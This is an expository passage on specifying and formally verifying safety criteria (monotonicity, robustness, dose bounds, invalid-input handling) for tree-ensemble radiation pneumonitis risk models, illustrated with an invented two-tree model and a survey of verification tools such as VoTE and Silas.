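Separate groups of clinicians and engineers should write the criteria for a radiation risk model from the same list of hazards, without seeing each other's work, and then compare the results. The National Academies recommend using independent teams in this way and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement doesn't guarantee validity, since two teams from the same hospital may well overlook the same problem. Disagreement is probably more useful. If one team uses "mean lung dose" for both lungs together and the other uses it for each lung separately, they have found an ambiguity that no proof about the model would have revealed.

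Incompleteness has no comparable remedy, but the existing criteria are still useful. A proof that no patient with two lungs and a mean dose above 20 Gy will score below 0.20 remains valid however many other criteria are missing. Writing criteria can also uncover some of the missing ones. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends attempting a formal model even when it cannot settle the question, because building one forces people to explore the problem. The danger is that people claim too much, which AMLAS partly addresses by recording as an explicit assumption that the safety requirements allocated to the model are correct. Otherwise, a misstated requirement would go unnoticed through every later stage, even if the model were proved to meet it.

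## Criteria on how the prediction may vary with the patient's data

Many safety criteria restrict how a model's score may change when the patient's data change. Four apply to almost any radiation risk model. A higher dose must not lower the score, a small measurement error must not reverse the decision, no patient above a stated dose may score as low risk, and the software must not give a score without warning when data are missing, impossible or unlike anything in the training data. None of the four depends on what happens to patients afterwards, so a team can check them on the model alone. The criteria are hard to word, because the obvious version of each sometimes rejects a good model or passes a bad one.

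### An invented model with two trees

The following model is an invention for illustration, and no clinic uses it. It estimates the risk of pneumonitis from the mean lung dose and the patient's age by adding the outputs of two decision trees. Tree A uses only the dose and gives 0.06 below 12 Gy, 0.14 from 12 to below 20 Gy, and 0.24 from 20 Gy. Tree B uses both inputs. Below 18 Gy it gives 0.10 to patients under 65 and 0.16 to those of 65 or over. From 18 Gy it gives 0.04 to the younger group and 0.18 to the older one. The sums are:

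| Mean lung dose | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 Gy | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22 |
| 12 to below 18 Gy | 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24 | 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30 |
| 18 to below 20 Gy | 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 | 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32 |
| 20 Gy or more | 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 | 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42 |

The clinic reviews every plan with a score of 0.20 or more. A 60-year-old with a mean lung dose of 17 Gy scores 0.24, so the clinic reviews the plan. At 19 Gy the same patient scores 0.18, and the clinic does not review it. Yet the model satisfies the earlier criterion that every patient at 20 Gy or more must score at least 0.20, since the lowest score in that range is 0.28. A clinic that checked only this criterion would approve a model whose score can fall below the review threshold when the dose rises.

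### Monotonicity in dose

Monotonicity is the criterion that the predicted risk never falls when a harmful factor rises and all else stays equal. Write a patient as $(d, r)$, where $d$ is the mean lung dose and $r$ is everything else in the record. Then the criterion is:

$$\text{for all } (d,r),\,(d',r) \in X:\quad d \le d' \;\Rightarrow\; f(d,r) \le f(d',r)$$

The criterion guards against choosing the worse of two plans. Planners often compare several plans for one patient, and with the invented model they could make a 60-year-old's plan pass the review by adding 2 Gy to the lung. The scores of patients aged 65 and over rise with dose at every step, so the model breaks the criterion only for patients under 65.

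Real tree ensembles make the same mistake. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch to train and test models that predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. A gradient-boosting model classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly. But for one combination of the other inputs, stronger shaking (0.52 g instead of 0.42 g) lowered its estimate of the danger, which contradicts basic soil mechanics.

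"All else equal" is a problematic condition when a model uses several measures of the same dose. Suppose the inputs include both the mean lung dose and V5, the share of the lung that receives at least 5 Gy. In one plan, 40% of the lung receives 50 Gy and the rest receives none. In another, 20% receives 50 Gy and 80% receives 12.5 Gy. Both have a mean of 20 Gy, but V5 rises from 40% to 100%. If the lung is somewhat more sensitive to high doses than the mean suggests, the second plan is safer. With $n = 0.7$, which lies inside the confidence interval that Marks and colleagues reported, the generalised equivalent uniform dose falls from 26.3 to 22.0 Gy. A model whose score fell as V5 rose would then be right, because raising V5 at a constant mean requires lowering the dose elsewhere in the lung.

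It is safer to define "more dose" on the whole histogram. Let $V_D(x)$ be the share of patient $x$'s lung that receives at least dose $D$. If everything except the dose is the same for $x$ and $x'$, the criterion becomes:

$$V_D(x) \le V_D(x') \text{ for every dose } D \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

This version applies only when one plan exposes at least as much of the lung as the other at every dose level. It does not apply to the two plans above, since one has the higher V5 and the other the higher V20. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, sketches an alternative starting from two cases that experts can rank by danger. The score of any case on the straight line between them must then stay within the range of their two scores. His experiments with it are preliminary.

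The relation between dose and harm in patient data can also be misleading because doctors tend to give frail patients lower doses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a clinic treated 100 patients at 10 Gy, 60 of them frail, and 100 patients at 16 Gy, 10 of them frail. Frail patients have a 30% risk of injury at the lower dose and 40% at the higher one, while fit patients have 5% and 10%. The higher dose is riskier for both groups, but the overall injury rate in the clinic's records is 20% at 10 Gy and 13% at 16 Gy.

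A model with dose as its only input would learn those two percentages. They are accurate forecasts for the clinic's usual patients but useless for predicting how a different dose would affect a particular patient. Forcing the model to be monotone in dose does not help much either. The best monotone fit gives both dose groups a risk of about 16.5%, which is below the warning threshold of 0.20, so the model no longer flags patients at 10 Gy even though most of them have a risk of 30%. The proper fix is to add frailty to the inputs, after which the risk rises with dose for both frail and non-frail patients.

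A violation of monotonicity can therefore be a sign that the model lacks an important input. Kumar's results may be an example. His second type of model adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. Requiring its score never to fall as the shaking increased cut the accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%. The constraint could hardly have lowered accuracy that much if the model had violated it in only a few unusual cases. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of shaking partly reflects location, and perhaps soil type, which was not an input. That explanation is a guess, but a large loss of accuracy is a reason to look for a missing variable before imposing the constraint on a clinical model.

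### Robustness to measurement and contouring error

The mean lung dose depends on where a doctor draws the edge of the lung. Suppose one doctor outlines 3,000 cm³ of healthy lung with a mean dose of 17.5 Gy. A colleague also counts as lung a 50 cm³ strip beside the tumour that receives 60 Gy, which raises the mean to 18.2 Gy. In the invented model, this change lowers a 60-year-old's score from 0.24 to 0.18, so whether anyone reviews the plan depends on which doctor drew the outline.

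Robustness is the criterion that such small changes do not alter the decision. Let $a(x)$ be the decision for patient $x$, either "review" or "no review", and let $\delta_i$ be the largest error that the team expects in input $i$:

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \delta_i \text{ for every input } i \;\Rightarrow\; a(x) = a(x')$$

Gisolfi uses nearly the same definition, with a separate tolerance for each input. A tolerance can be zero, which suits age, since hospitals know their patients' dates of birth. He considers choosing the tolerances for tables of dissimilar measurements an open problem. For lung dose, a clinic could have several doctors outline the same patients' lungs and see how much the mean doses differ.

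A model can satisfy the robustness criterion for every patient only if it flags all of them or none, which would make it useless. If a model flags one patient and clears another, the first patient's data can be changed into the second's in steps smaller than the tolerances. The decision must flip at some step, and the patients on both sides of that step violate the criterion. In the invented model with a tolerance of 1 Gy, the criterion fails for patients under 65 with a dose from 11 to just under 13 Gy or from 17 to just under 21 Gy. The first range surrounds the unavoidable decision boundary. The second exists only because the score dips, so a robustness check would also have led the team to the fault in monotonicity.

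One option is to check the model on a list of actual patients and report how many of the predictions are robust. Gisolfi ran a similar check on a tree ensemble that screens vehicles for radioactive material at US ports of entry. His data had more than 100,000 scans with over 300 features each. When every feature could shift by up to 0.1% of its standard deviation, 99.4% of the decisions were stable. This fell to 22% at 1% of a standard deviation and to 0.15% at one full standard deviation.

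These percentages describe the worst possible combination of 300 small errors. Ordinary measurement errors rarely combine that way, and a model with two or three inputs is much less vulnerable to them. The share of robust cases also depends on the complexity of the trees. In Gisolfi's tests on simulated vehicle collisions, ensembles of 25 shallow trees (up to 5 questions deep) were robust for 78% of the test cases and 83% accurate. With trees up to 20 questions deep, accuracy rose to 95% and robustness fell to 31%. On images of handwritten digits, however, deeper trees were both more accurate and more robust.

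Another solution is to limit how far the score may move, whatever the decision:

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \delta_i \text{ for every input } i \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

A model can meet this version everywhere, and a smooth formula does so easily. The QUANTEC curve never rises by more than about 3.2 percentage points per gray, so it passes with a tolerance of 1 Gy and $\varepsilon = 0.04$. The invented model fails because its score jumps by 10 points at 20 Gy. Near the threshold, however, even a one-point change can reverse the decision. A cautious clinic could review every plan that would reach the threshold at some dose within the margin of error. This protects patients near the threshold but causes more false alarms.

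Robustness is also not evidence that a decision is correct. Gisolfi argues that a model should be robust only when it is right, and he compared six candidate screening models on this basis. He tested one of them, at the setting that allowed the most false alarms, by letting every feature shift by up to a quarter of its interquartile range (the span of the middle half of its values). No such shift changed the model's decision for 94% of the dangerous vehicles it had correctly flagged, or for 86% of those it had missed. A team that reports robustness should therefore report it separately for correct decisions and for errors.

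### Bounds in critical regions

A critical region is a set of patients for whom a low score would be indefensible. If $C$ is the region and $\ell$ is the lowest acceptable score, the criterion is:

$$x \in C \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge \ell$$

The earlier bound has this form, where $C$ is the set of patients at 20 Gy or more and $\ell = 0.20$. It guards against the most serious kind of miss, a heavily irradiated patient whose plan nobody reviews.

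Monotonicity cannot replace a criterion on the level of the score. A model that gives every patient a score of 0.15 is monotone and robust, but it never flags anyone. Kumar found a less obvious example in landslide prediction. One of his rules required that sites with groundwater more than 5 m deep never be classed as likely to slide. His model was monotone in all four inputs but still gave a site with groundwater at 5.003 m a 50.3% probability of sliding. He points out that monotonicity fixes the direction in which an input moves the score, but not the level the score reaches.

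A constant floor can also be too weak. In the invented model, a 60-year-old at 35 Gy scores 0.28, which passes the bound. The QUANTEC formula gives a risk of 63% at that dose. The clinic would review the plan, but a doctor who read the score as a probability would think the risk was less than half what the formula gives. A floor that rises with dose would detect this underestimate.

*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) generalises the idea by looking for the largest gap between a model and a trusted reference model over a stated set of inputs. The reference can be an established formula from the field or an earlier version of the model that has worked well in use. For patients with a mean lung dose of up to 35 Gy, the largest gap between the invented model and the QUANTEC curve is 35 percentage points, and it occurs for this patient. A gap does not show which model is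 wrong. If the reference underestimates the risk as badly as QUANTEC did for Chen and colleagues' patients, a better model should deviate from it.

The criteria also need to limit overestimates. The invented model gives a 70-year-old a score of 0.22 at any dose below 12 Gy, even at 2 Gy, where the QUANTEC curve gives a risk under 3%. It therefore flags every patient aged 65 or over, and a clinic that responded by cutting the dose might weaken their treatment needlessly. The corresponding criterion sets a maximum score at low doses, for example by requiring every patient who receives less than 5 Gy to score below 0.20.

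Norris and Triska (2024), in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, show how to derive limits in both directions from clinical judgement. They studied the standard "3+3" design for first trials of cancer drugs, in which small groups of patients receive increasing doses. They wrote down which decisions investigators would regret, rather than copying the design's procedure. Raising the dose is regrettable unless at least three patients have received the current one and at most one in six of them had a severe reaction. Lowering the dose is regrettable if the current one looked tolerable and the lower one turns out to cause very little toxicity, since patients may then get too little of the drug to benefit. Together with a cap on severe reactions at any one dose and a preference for higher doses, these statements reproduce the design's rules. A radiotherapy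 team could similarly write down which injuries and which needless changes of plan would make it regret having relied on a score.

The limit in a criterion needs to be justified, because a wrong limit makes the criterion wrong. Gisolfi's work on hospital alarms illustrates the problem. He trained two tree ensembles to recognise severe events from the same records of patients' vital signs, one using a doctor's labels and the other a nurse's. He then checked rules such as "a heart rate above 130 always counts as severe", looking only at inputs very close to the training data. Any such rule holds if the alarm threshold is low enough, so he looked for the highest threshold at which each rule held. For the heart-rate rule, it was 0.80 in the model trained on the nurse's labels and only 0.27 in the one trained on the doctor's. Gisolfi suggests that the doctor may have had a higher limit in mind,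 perhaps 150.

Both models satisfied a rule about blood pressure (above 150 systolic and 100 diastolic) only when the threshold was zero, which means an alarm for every patient. The rule may well be at fault, because readings slightly above 150 over 100 are common in people with chronic high blood pressure and are not usually an emergency on their own. If the rule is sound, it is worrying that both models fail it.

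The 20 Gy threshold for lung dose is open to the same doubt. Patients with one lung, for whom the advised limit is 8 Gy, need their own critical region. Even for patients with two lungs, 20 Gy looks far too high given Chen and colleagues' data. But lowering the threshold to 10 Gy, about the average dose in their main group, would put roughly half of those patients in the critical region, and the model would have to flag them all. A critical region works best for doses that nearly every clinician would want to review.

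### Missing, impossible and unfamiliar inputs

A tree ensemble produces a score for almost any input, even when data are missing. If the lung dose of a 60-year-old is missing and the software stores it as zero, the invented model gives 0.16 and the patient needs no review. If the software stores it as an undefined number, every test of the form "is the dose below 12?" is false in most programming languages, so the patient ends up in the highest dose group with a score of 0.28 and needs review. The way the software stores a missing dose can therefore change the decision, regardless of the patient's actual dose.

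The fourth criterion requires the software to refuse such cases, or at least to attach a warning. Let $V$ be the set of acceptable records and $s(x)$ the output that the clinician sees:

$$x \notin V \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) = \text{“no score”}$$

This criterion guards against decisions based on meaningless numbers. It applies to the software around the model as much as to the model itself. It also supports the other three criteria, which hold for every patient in the stated range $X$. If $V$ lies inside $X$, they hold for every patient who receives a score.

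Checking for missing values is simple. Impossible values are harder, because many errors look plausible on their own. If someone types 21 Gy as 2.1, the number is a perfectly possible lung dose, and a 60-year-old's score falls from 0.28 to 0.16. A second input can expose the slip. The part of the lung that receives 20 Gy or more already contributes at least $20 \times V_{20}$ to the mean, with $V_{20}$ written as a fraction:

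$$\text{MLD} \ge 20 \text{ Gy} \times V_{20}$$

If V20 is 30%, the mean dose must be at least 6 Gy, so a mean of 2.1 Gy is impossible. Rules like this also help when a team searches for violations of the other criteria. Gisolfi notes that such a search can turn up impossible cases, such as a married person below the legal age for marriage, and that nobody could easily list every rule that excludes them.

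Unfamiliar patients are the most difficult. A 60-year-old with one lung and a mean dose of 11 Gy scores 0.16 in the invented model, although the dose is above the 8 Gy limit for such patients. Neither of the two inputs is unusual, so the software can refuse this case only if it checks the number of lungs, which the model does not use. So $V$ has to cover the whole record, and someone has to think of the relevant facts in advance.

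The model's own confidence is a poor substitute. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* recommends monitoring a system while it runs, but warns that the probabilities from complex models such as neural networks do not fully represent the models' uncertainty. The invented model has an even simpler problem, because it returns the same 0.28 for 21 Gy and for a dose entered in the wrong unit, as 1,700 instead of 17.

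A more general test measures how close the new patient is to the training patients. To keep his searches realistic, Gisolfi draws a box around each training record and searches only inside the boxes. A clinic could use the same boxes to decide whom to score, but they stop working as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are 1,000 training patients, the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve, and each box extends a quarter of a standard deviation in every direction. With two inputs, a new patient lies in about 20 boxes on average. With ten inputs, the chance of lying in any box is about three in a million. Real inputs are correlated, so the chance would be higher, but a strict test would still exclude most patients.

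A test that lets the model refuse to give a score disproportionately excludes patients with rare conditions, who may need a warning more than anyone. A refusal should therefore send the plan to a doctor for review. If it only leaves the score blank, a busy team may take the blank to mean there is no warning.

### Equal treatment of patient groups

People disagree about whether fairness belongs on this list. One common definition, individual fairness, requires a model to give similar scores to two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. Mathematically, it is the second version of robustness with a very large tolerance for the protected attribute and little or none for the other inputs. Gisolfi checks it with the same method. He used the violations in a model that predicted who earns more than $50,000 to map which groups the model favoured.

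Vehicle-screening models provide a good argument for including equal treatment as a safety criterion. Physicists wanted the type of vehicle to make no difference to the result, because a smuggler could otherwise choose a vehicle that evades detection. Six models had almost the same accuracy, between 98.6 and 98.7%. Three met the requirement on every test scan, and the other three broke it in a few cases. In one of these cases, the model would have passed a dangerous source as safe if the vehicle had been slightly smaller and its load lighter. A clinic could likewise require that a change in a patient's type of insurance never removes a warning.

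In medicine, though, many protected attributes may affect the risk. The invented model gives older patients 6 points more than younger ones below 18 Gy and 14 points more above it, so it violates individual fairness with respect to age at every dose. If older lungs are more vulnerable, giving a 70-year-old at 19 Gy the younger patients' score of 0.18 would treat them equally but remove a justified warning.

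The criterion is also too easy to satisfy. A model that doesn't use sex as an input satisfies it, because a man and a woman with otherwise identical data get the same score. The model can still be much less accurate for women, as expected if nearly all its training patients were men, like those in the kidney-failure example from Hawkins and colleagues. Finding that harm requires measuring each group's error rate on patient data.

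Equal treatment therefore seems to belong among the safety criteria when an attribute has no plausible effect on the injury and a difference in score could harm someone. For age and sex, a clinic should care more about accurate scores in each group than equal ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out a practical difficulty in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Fairness, robustness and privacy can conflict, and many such properties have no formal specification.

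### Explainability

Explainability matters because people cannot correct a score they do not understand. A doctor who sees that a low score rests mainly on a mistyped dose can ignore the score. Bensalem and colleagues list explainable decisions first in their summary of the criteria proposed in the literature for safety-critical systems. An interpretable model that experts have examined can also serve as the trusted reference in the comparison that *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes.

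However, explanations do not reliably expose violations of the other criteria. Kumar tested SHAP, a popular method that divides a score into a contribution from each input, on a site with groundwater at 5.65 m. His model rated the site 91% likely to slide, contrary to his groundwater rule. SHAP attributed the high score to the site's distance from the nearest drop in the ground, the shaking and the slope. It ranked groundwater last of the four inputs, so an engineer reading the explanation would probably have found the prediction reasonable.

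SHAP's account may have been accurate, because the model did give groundwater little weight, and that was the fault. An engineer who had the groundwater rule in mind could have noticed this, but would have been relying on the rule to recognise it as a fault. The model that adds up a separate curve for each input is a standard example of an interpretable model, yet without constraints it broke all four of Kumar's rules, as did the less readable model. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* observes that, in practice, designers use interpretability methods mainly to improve their models and not to support a safety assessment.

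Some explanations are exact enough to check. Kumar describes one kind, a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. If $x^*$ is a flagged patient and $S$ is the set, then:

$$x_j = x^*_j \text{ for every input } j \text{ in } S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ge 0.20$$

A statement like this is true or false, so it has the form of a safety criterion, but it can be true of a bad model. For a 70-year-old in the invented model, $S$ contains only age, because everyone aged 65 or over scores at least 0.22. The explanation is correct, and it shows that the lung dose does not affect whether an older patient's plan goes to review. A physicist who read it would have good reason to ask for an upper limit on scores at low doses.

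## Proving a criterion or finding the patient who breaks it

Testing a model on past patients can show that it breaks a criterion, but finding no failures does not prove that it never will. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients are under 65 with a mean lung dose of 18 to 20 Gy, the group in which the invented two-tree model's score dips. A test on 100 randomly chosen patients has a 13% chance of including none of them. If the model meets the criterion for all $N$ randomly chosen patients, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ (at 95% confidence), so even a test on 300 patients that finds no failures is compatible with failures in 1% of patients.

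Monotonicity is harder to test because it compares two doses for the same patient, and each patient received only one. The tester therefore has to create the comparison by altering the dose in a real record. Inventing patients on a regular grid covers more possibilities, but Kumar found that even a very fine grid can miss a violation. One of his rules for earthquake ground movement was that a model must never predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 km from the nearest drop in the ground if the shaking is weaker than 0.35 g. He tested his gradient-boosting model on 200 evenly spaced values of each of the four inputs, or 1.6 billion combinations. The search took about three minutes and found no violation. A proof tool then found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid had missed the violations because they lay in a strip 5 m wide, and neighbouring grid points were about 17 m apart.

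A proof covers every value in the stated range, including those between the grid points.

### Checking a tree ensemble box by box

A tree ensemble gives the same score to every patient who reaches the same leaf in each tree. The number of leaf combinations is finite, so a program can in principle check them all. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool built on this idea.

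Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for each input. In the invented model, tree A has three leaves and tree B has four, so there are 12 pairs. A patient can reach both leaves of a pair only if their boxes overlap:

| | B: under 65, below 18 Gy (0.10) | B: 65 or over, below 18 Gy (0.16) | B: under 65, 18 Gy or more (0.04) | B: 65 or over, 18 Gy or more (0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
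| A: below 12 Gy (0.06) | 0.16 | 0.22 | impossible | impossible |
| A: 12 to below 20 Gy (0.14) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| A: 20 Gy or more (0.24) | impossible | impossible | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Four pairs are impossible because no dose is both below 12 Gy and at least 18 Gy, or both below 18 Gy and at least 20 Gy. Dropping them leaves eight boxes that together contain every possible patient, and each box has a single score.

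The program then checks the criterion on each box. Two boxes contain patients at 20 Gy or more, with scores of 0.28 and 0.42, so the model satisfies the criterion that these patients score at least 0.20. To check monotonicity, the program compares boxes that differ only in dose, which here are boxes for the same age group. Each of the two age groups has four dose ranges, so there are six steps up in dose. The score rises at five of them and falls at one, from 0.24 to 0.18 at 18 Gy for patients under 65. The 60-year-old at 17 and 19 Gy is one counterexample.

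The fault is in the leaf of tree B that gives 0.04 to younger patients at 18 Gy or more. Raising that value to 0.10 changes the younger group's scores to 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.34. These scores never fall as dose rises, so the repaired model is monotone in dose for every patient. No smaller value works, because the score in the box from 18 to 20 Gy must be at least 0.24 and tree A contributes only 0.14.

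Another repair would satisfy the same check. Lowering tree B's 0.10 leaf to 0.04 gives the younger group scores of 0.10, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.28, which are also monotone and still meet the bound at 20 Gy. But a 60-year-old at 17 Gy would then score 0.18 instead of 0.24, and nobody would review the plan. The proof cannot show which repair is better, because that depends on how often such patients are injured.

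### Giving the question to a solver

Instead of listing the boxes, a team can translate the model into a logical formula, add the negation of the criterion, and give both to a constraint solver. This is a general-purpose program that searches for values that make a set of conditions true. For monotonicity in the invented model, the question is whether there are two doses $d \le d'$ and an age $a$ such that

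$$A(d) + B(d,a) > A(d') + B(d',a)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the outputs of the two trees. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the model satisfies the criterion.

Kumar used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines logic with arithmetic. He wrote each tree as nested if-then-else expressions, such as "if the dose is below 12, then 0.06, else ...", and added the trees together. The 100 trees in his main model, each up to five questions deep, became one expression with 2,380 leaves.

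Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, check monotonicity by putting two copies of the model into the formula, one for each of two patients, and requiring every input except one to match. The same method can answer questions about robustness or about people who differ only in sex. They also add known facts about the subject so that the solver does not return impossible cases. For a radiation risk model, these facts would include that the mean lung dose is at least 20 Gy times V20.

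Mixed-integer programming can instead measure how badly a model breaks a criterion. It represents each leaf by a variable that is 1 if the patient reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise, and requires exactly one of these variables per tree to be 1. It then maximises or minimises a quantity, such as the fall in score caused by a higher dose. In the original two-tree model, the largest such fall is 0.06. A team might accept a fall of 0.001 but reject the model over a fall of 0.06 that crosses the action threshold.

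### What the proof is about

The solver works on a translation of the model, and the translation can be wrong. Kumar points out that gradient boosting stores a constant base score separately from the trees, and that leaving it out shifts every output. Rounding can also make the translation differ from the model. His model used 32-bit numbers while the solver calculates exactly, so he converted the thresholds and inputs to match.

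A translation error is easier to notice when the solver finds a counterexample, because anyone can run the real model on that case, as Kumar did for every counterexample. If a faulty translation yields a proof, there is no case to run. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, therefore translated each model into the new format, translated it back, and checked that the result matched the original.

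The proof also doesn't cover the lung outline, the software that fills in missing values, or the patient's actual risk. A proof about the control software of a radiation machine, such as one for neutron therapy, can address harm to the patient more directly. Its criterion might be that the beam stays off whenever the machine's settings differ from the prescription. If the software breaks that rule, a patient may receive the wrong dose within seconds. A risk model that breaks monotonicity causes harm only if the wrong score changes a decision and the patient would otherwise have avoided the injury. Meeting the criterion also does more for safety in the machine, because it removes one way of delivering a wrong dose, whereas a monotone risk model can still be wrong about every patient.

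### Quick bounds and single trees

VoTE often does not need to check every combination of leaves. It first makes a rough estimate of the score's range by adding up the lowest leaf of each tree, and then the highest. For the original two-tree model, this gives 0.10 to 0.42, which is enough to prove that no patient scores below 0.08. The estimate cannot prove that no patient scores below 0.15, although this is true. No patient can reach the lowest leaves of both trees, so the real minimum is 0.16 rather than 0.10.

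When the rough estimate isn't enough to answer the question, VoTE picks a tree, divides the patients according to that tree's leaves, and estimates the range again for each group. It repeats this with more trees until it has an answer, which it always reaches given enough time. How often the rough estimate is enough depends on the model. In the 2019 experiments, VoTE proved within fractions of a second that random forests always output probabilities between 0 and 1. The rough estimates were too wide for gradient boosting, and the largest model took almost two and a half hours.

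*Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool of the same name that checks a rule such as "no patient at 20 Gy or more is low risk" against each tree separately, so it doesn't need to combine them. A forest can classify a patient as low risk only if at least one of its trees does. So if no tree breaks the rule, the forest doesn't either.

A forest can be safe even if one of its trees breaks the rule, because the other trees may always outvote it. In that case, Silas fails to confirm that the forest is safe. The method is also a poor fit for the invented model, because each of its trees supplies only part of the score. Tree B never gives more than 0.18, so on its own it would class everyone as low risk, although the full model gives at least 0.28 to every patient at 20 Gy or more.

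A similar shortcut can prove that a sum of trees is monotone. If no tree's output falls as the dose rises, the total cannot fall either. Kumar used this method to prove a 100-tree model monotone in 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the formula with two copies of the model. In the invented model, the shortcut correctly traces the fault to tree B. But it can also flag a tree when the total never falls. If tree B's dose question were at 20 Gy instead of 18 Gy, the fall in tree B would coincide with a larger rise in tree A. The younger group's scores would then be 0.16, 0.24 and 0.28, which is monotone, but tree B would still fail the check.

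A failed check on a single tree should therefore prompt a check of the whole ensemble before anyone changes the model.

### Finding every patient who breaks the rule

One counterexample does not show how many others there are. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that finds ranges containing all of them. Suppose a clinic requires the original two-tree model to give every patient at 12 Gy or more a score of at least 0.20, and the solver returns a 60-year-old at 19 Gy. The method extends the range around this patient a little at a time, to higher and lower doses and ages, and runs the solver on each new strip. It stops when the new strips contain no counterexamples. Here the range would cover roughly the patients under 65 from 18 to 20 Gy. The method then searches outside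 that range and repeats this until the solver proves that no counterexamples remain.

These ranges are meant for building a filter that keeps violating cases away from the model. A clinic could leave the model unchanged and send every patient in a range to a doctor. The ranges also include some inputs that do not violate the rule, so the filter would send more patients to a doctor than necessary. Sato and colleagues try to limit this by cutting each range into pieces and discarding those without violations.

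They tested the method on a model of house prices with seven inputs and 100 trees, each up to three questions deep. One rule was that a house with a very large living room must cost at least 500,000. Finding and trimming the range of violations took 822 runs of the solver and about 18 minutes, and the trimming reduced the range to 74% of its original volume. Proving that no price reached 10 million took one run and 1.5 seconds.

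The extent of a violation also helps us judge how serious it is. The strip that Kumar's grid missed lay between 2.500 and 2.505 km, so moving the limit in his rule by 5 m would have removed the violation. That limit was an engineering judgement, and nobody would reject a model over 5 m. By contrast, the unconstrained model broke his groundwater rule at every limit he tried, from 3 to 6 m in steps of half a metre.

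The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it checks | Result when the criterion fails | Scale reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoTE (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani) | Combinations of leaves, after a rough estimate | A box of violating inputs | 25 trees of depth 20 with six inputs; later 200 trees of depth 10 |
| Silas (Bride and colleagues) | Each tree separately | A tree that breaks the rule, even if the forest does not | 1,000 trees of depth 32 in under 20 minutes |
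| Range search (Sato and colleagues) | The whole ensemble, many times over | Ranges that contain every violation | About 200 trees, with a depth below 5 |

The scales are not a ranking, because the tools answered different questions on different data.

### Why the cost grows so fast

A tree of depth $k$ can have $2^k$ leaves, so $B$ such trees have up to $2^{kB}$ combinations of leaves. For 25 trees of depth 10, this is about $10^{75}$. Devos and colleagues note that even deciding whether an ensemble's output can ever exceed zero is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast for every ensemble, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

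Real ensembles are easier to check than one would expect from these numbers, because their trees split on the same few inputs, which makes most combinations impossible. If a model uses only dose and age, and its trees contain 50 different thresholds for each, the thresholds divide patients into at most 51 × 51 = 2,601 boxes, however many trees there are. With ten inputs and 50 thresholds for each, the limit is about $10^{17}$.

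The results for VoTE show the same contrast. With six inputs, VoTE took 42 minutes to check the robustness of a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 around 3,000 test cases. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, it could list all the boxes for at most four trees of depth 10, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours.

Verification time usually grows faster with the depth of the trees than with their number. Sato and colleagues found that each extra level of depth multiplied the time needed to find the violating ranges by roughly 10 to 100. The time for the tree-by-tree check in Silas also grows exponentially with depth, but only in proportion to the number of trees. Changing the training data can also affect verification time. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training cases, robustness improved by up to 10.5 percentage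 points and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. But verifying the largest forest took 21 times as long, or nearly 15 hours, apparently because the new trees had more full-length branches.

The amount of computation also depends on the question. Devos and colleagues remove every branch that the question rules out, which eliminated 80% of the leaves on average when they looked for small changes to an image. If the problem is still too hard, they divide the inputs into two parts and solve each separately. A search that runs out of time can then prove the criterion for some groups of patients and show which groups remain undecided.

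Questions may be hardest to settle near a model's limits. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, Devos and colleagues looked for two people who differed only in sex but received opposite predictions with a given confidence. They easily found such pairs at a confidence of up to 80%, and proved that there were none above 85%. Between those values, the solver could neither find a pair nor rule one out in 20 minutes. A clinic may have the same difficulty if it sets a bound close to the lowest score its model can produce.

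More recent results are encouraging for small models. In Kumar's 2026 study, each check of a single case took less than a second on the gradient-boosting model, which had 100 trees and four inputs. The slowest check of the model that adds up separate curves took 22 minutes. Kumar expects models with many more inputs to need approximations. He cites *Data-aware and scalable sensitivity analysis for decision tree ensembles* (2026), which analyzed ensembles of up to 800 trees.

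Verification therefore seems quite feasible for a radiation risk model that uses mean lung dose, age and a few clinical facts. It is much less certain for a model with dozens of histogram points and CT features. The safer version of monotonicity, which compares whole histograms, is even harder to verify because the two patients being compared may differ in every dose input at once.

### Neural networks

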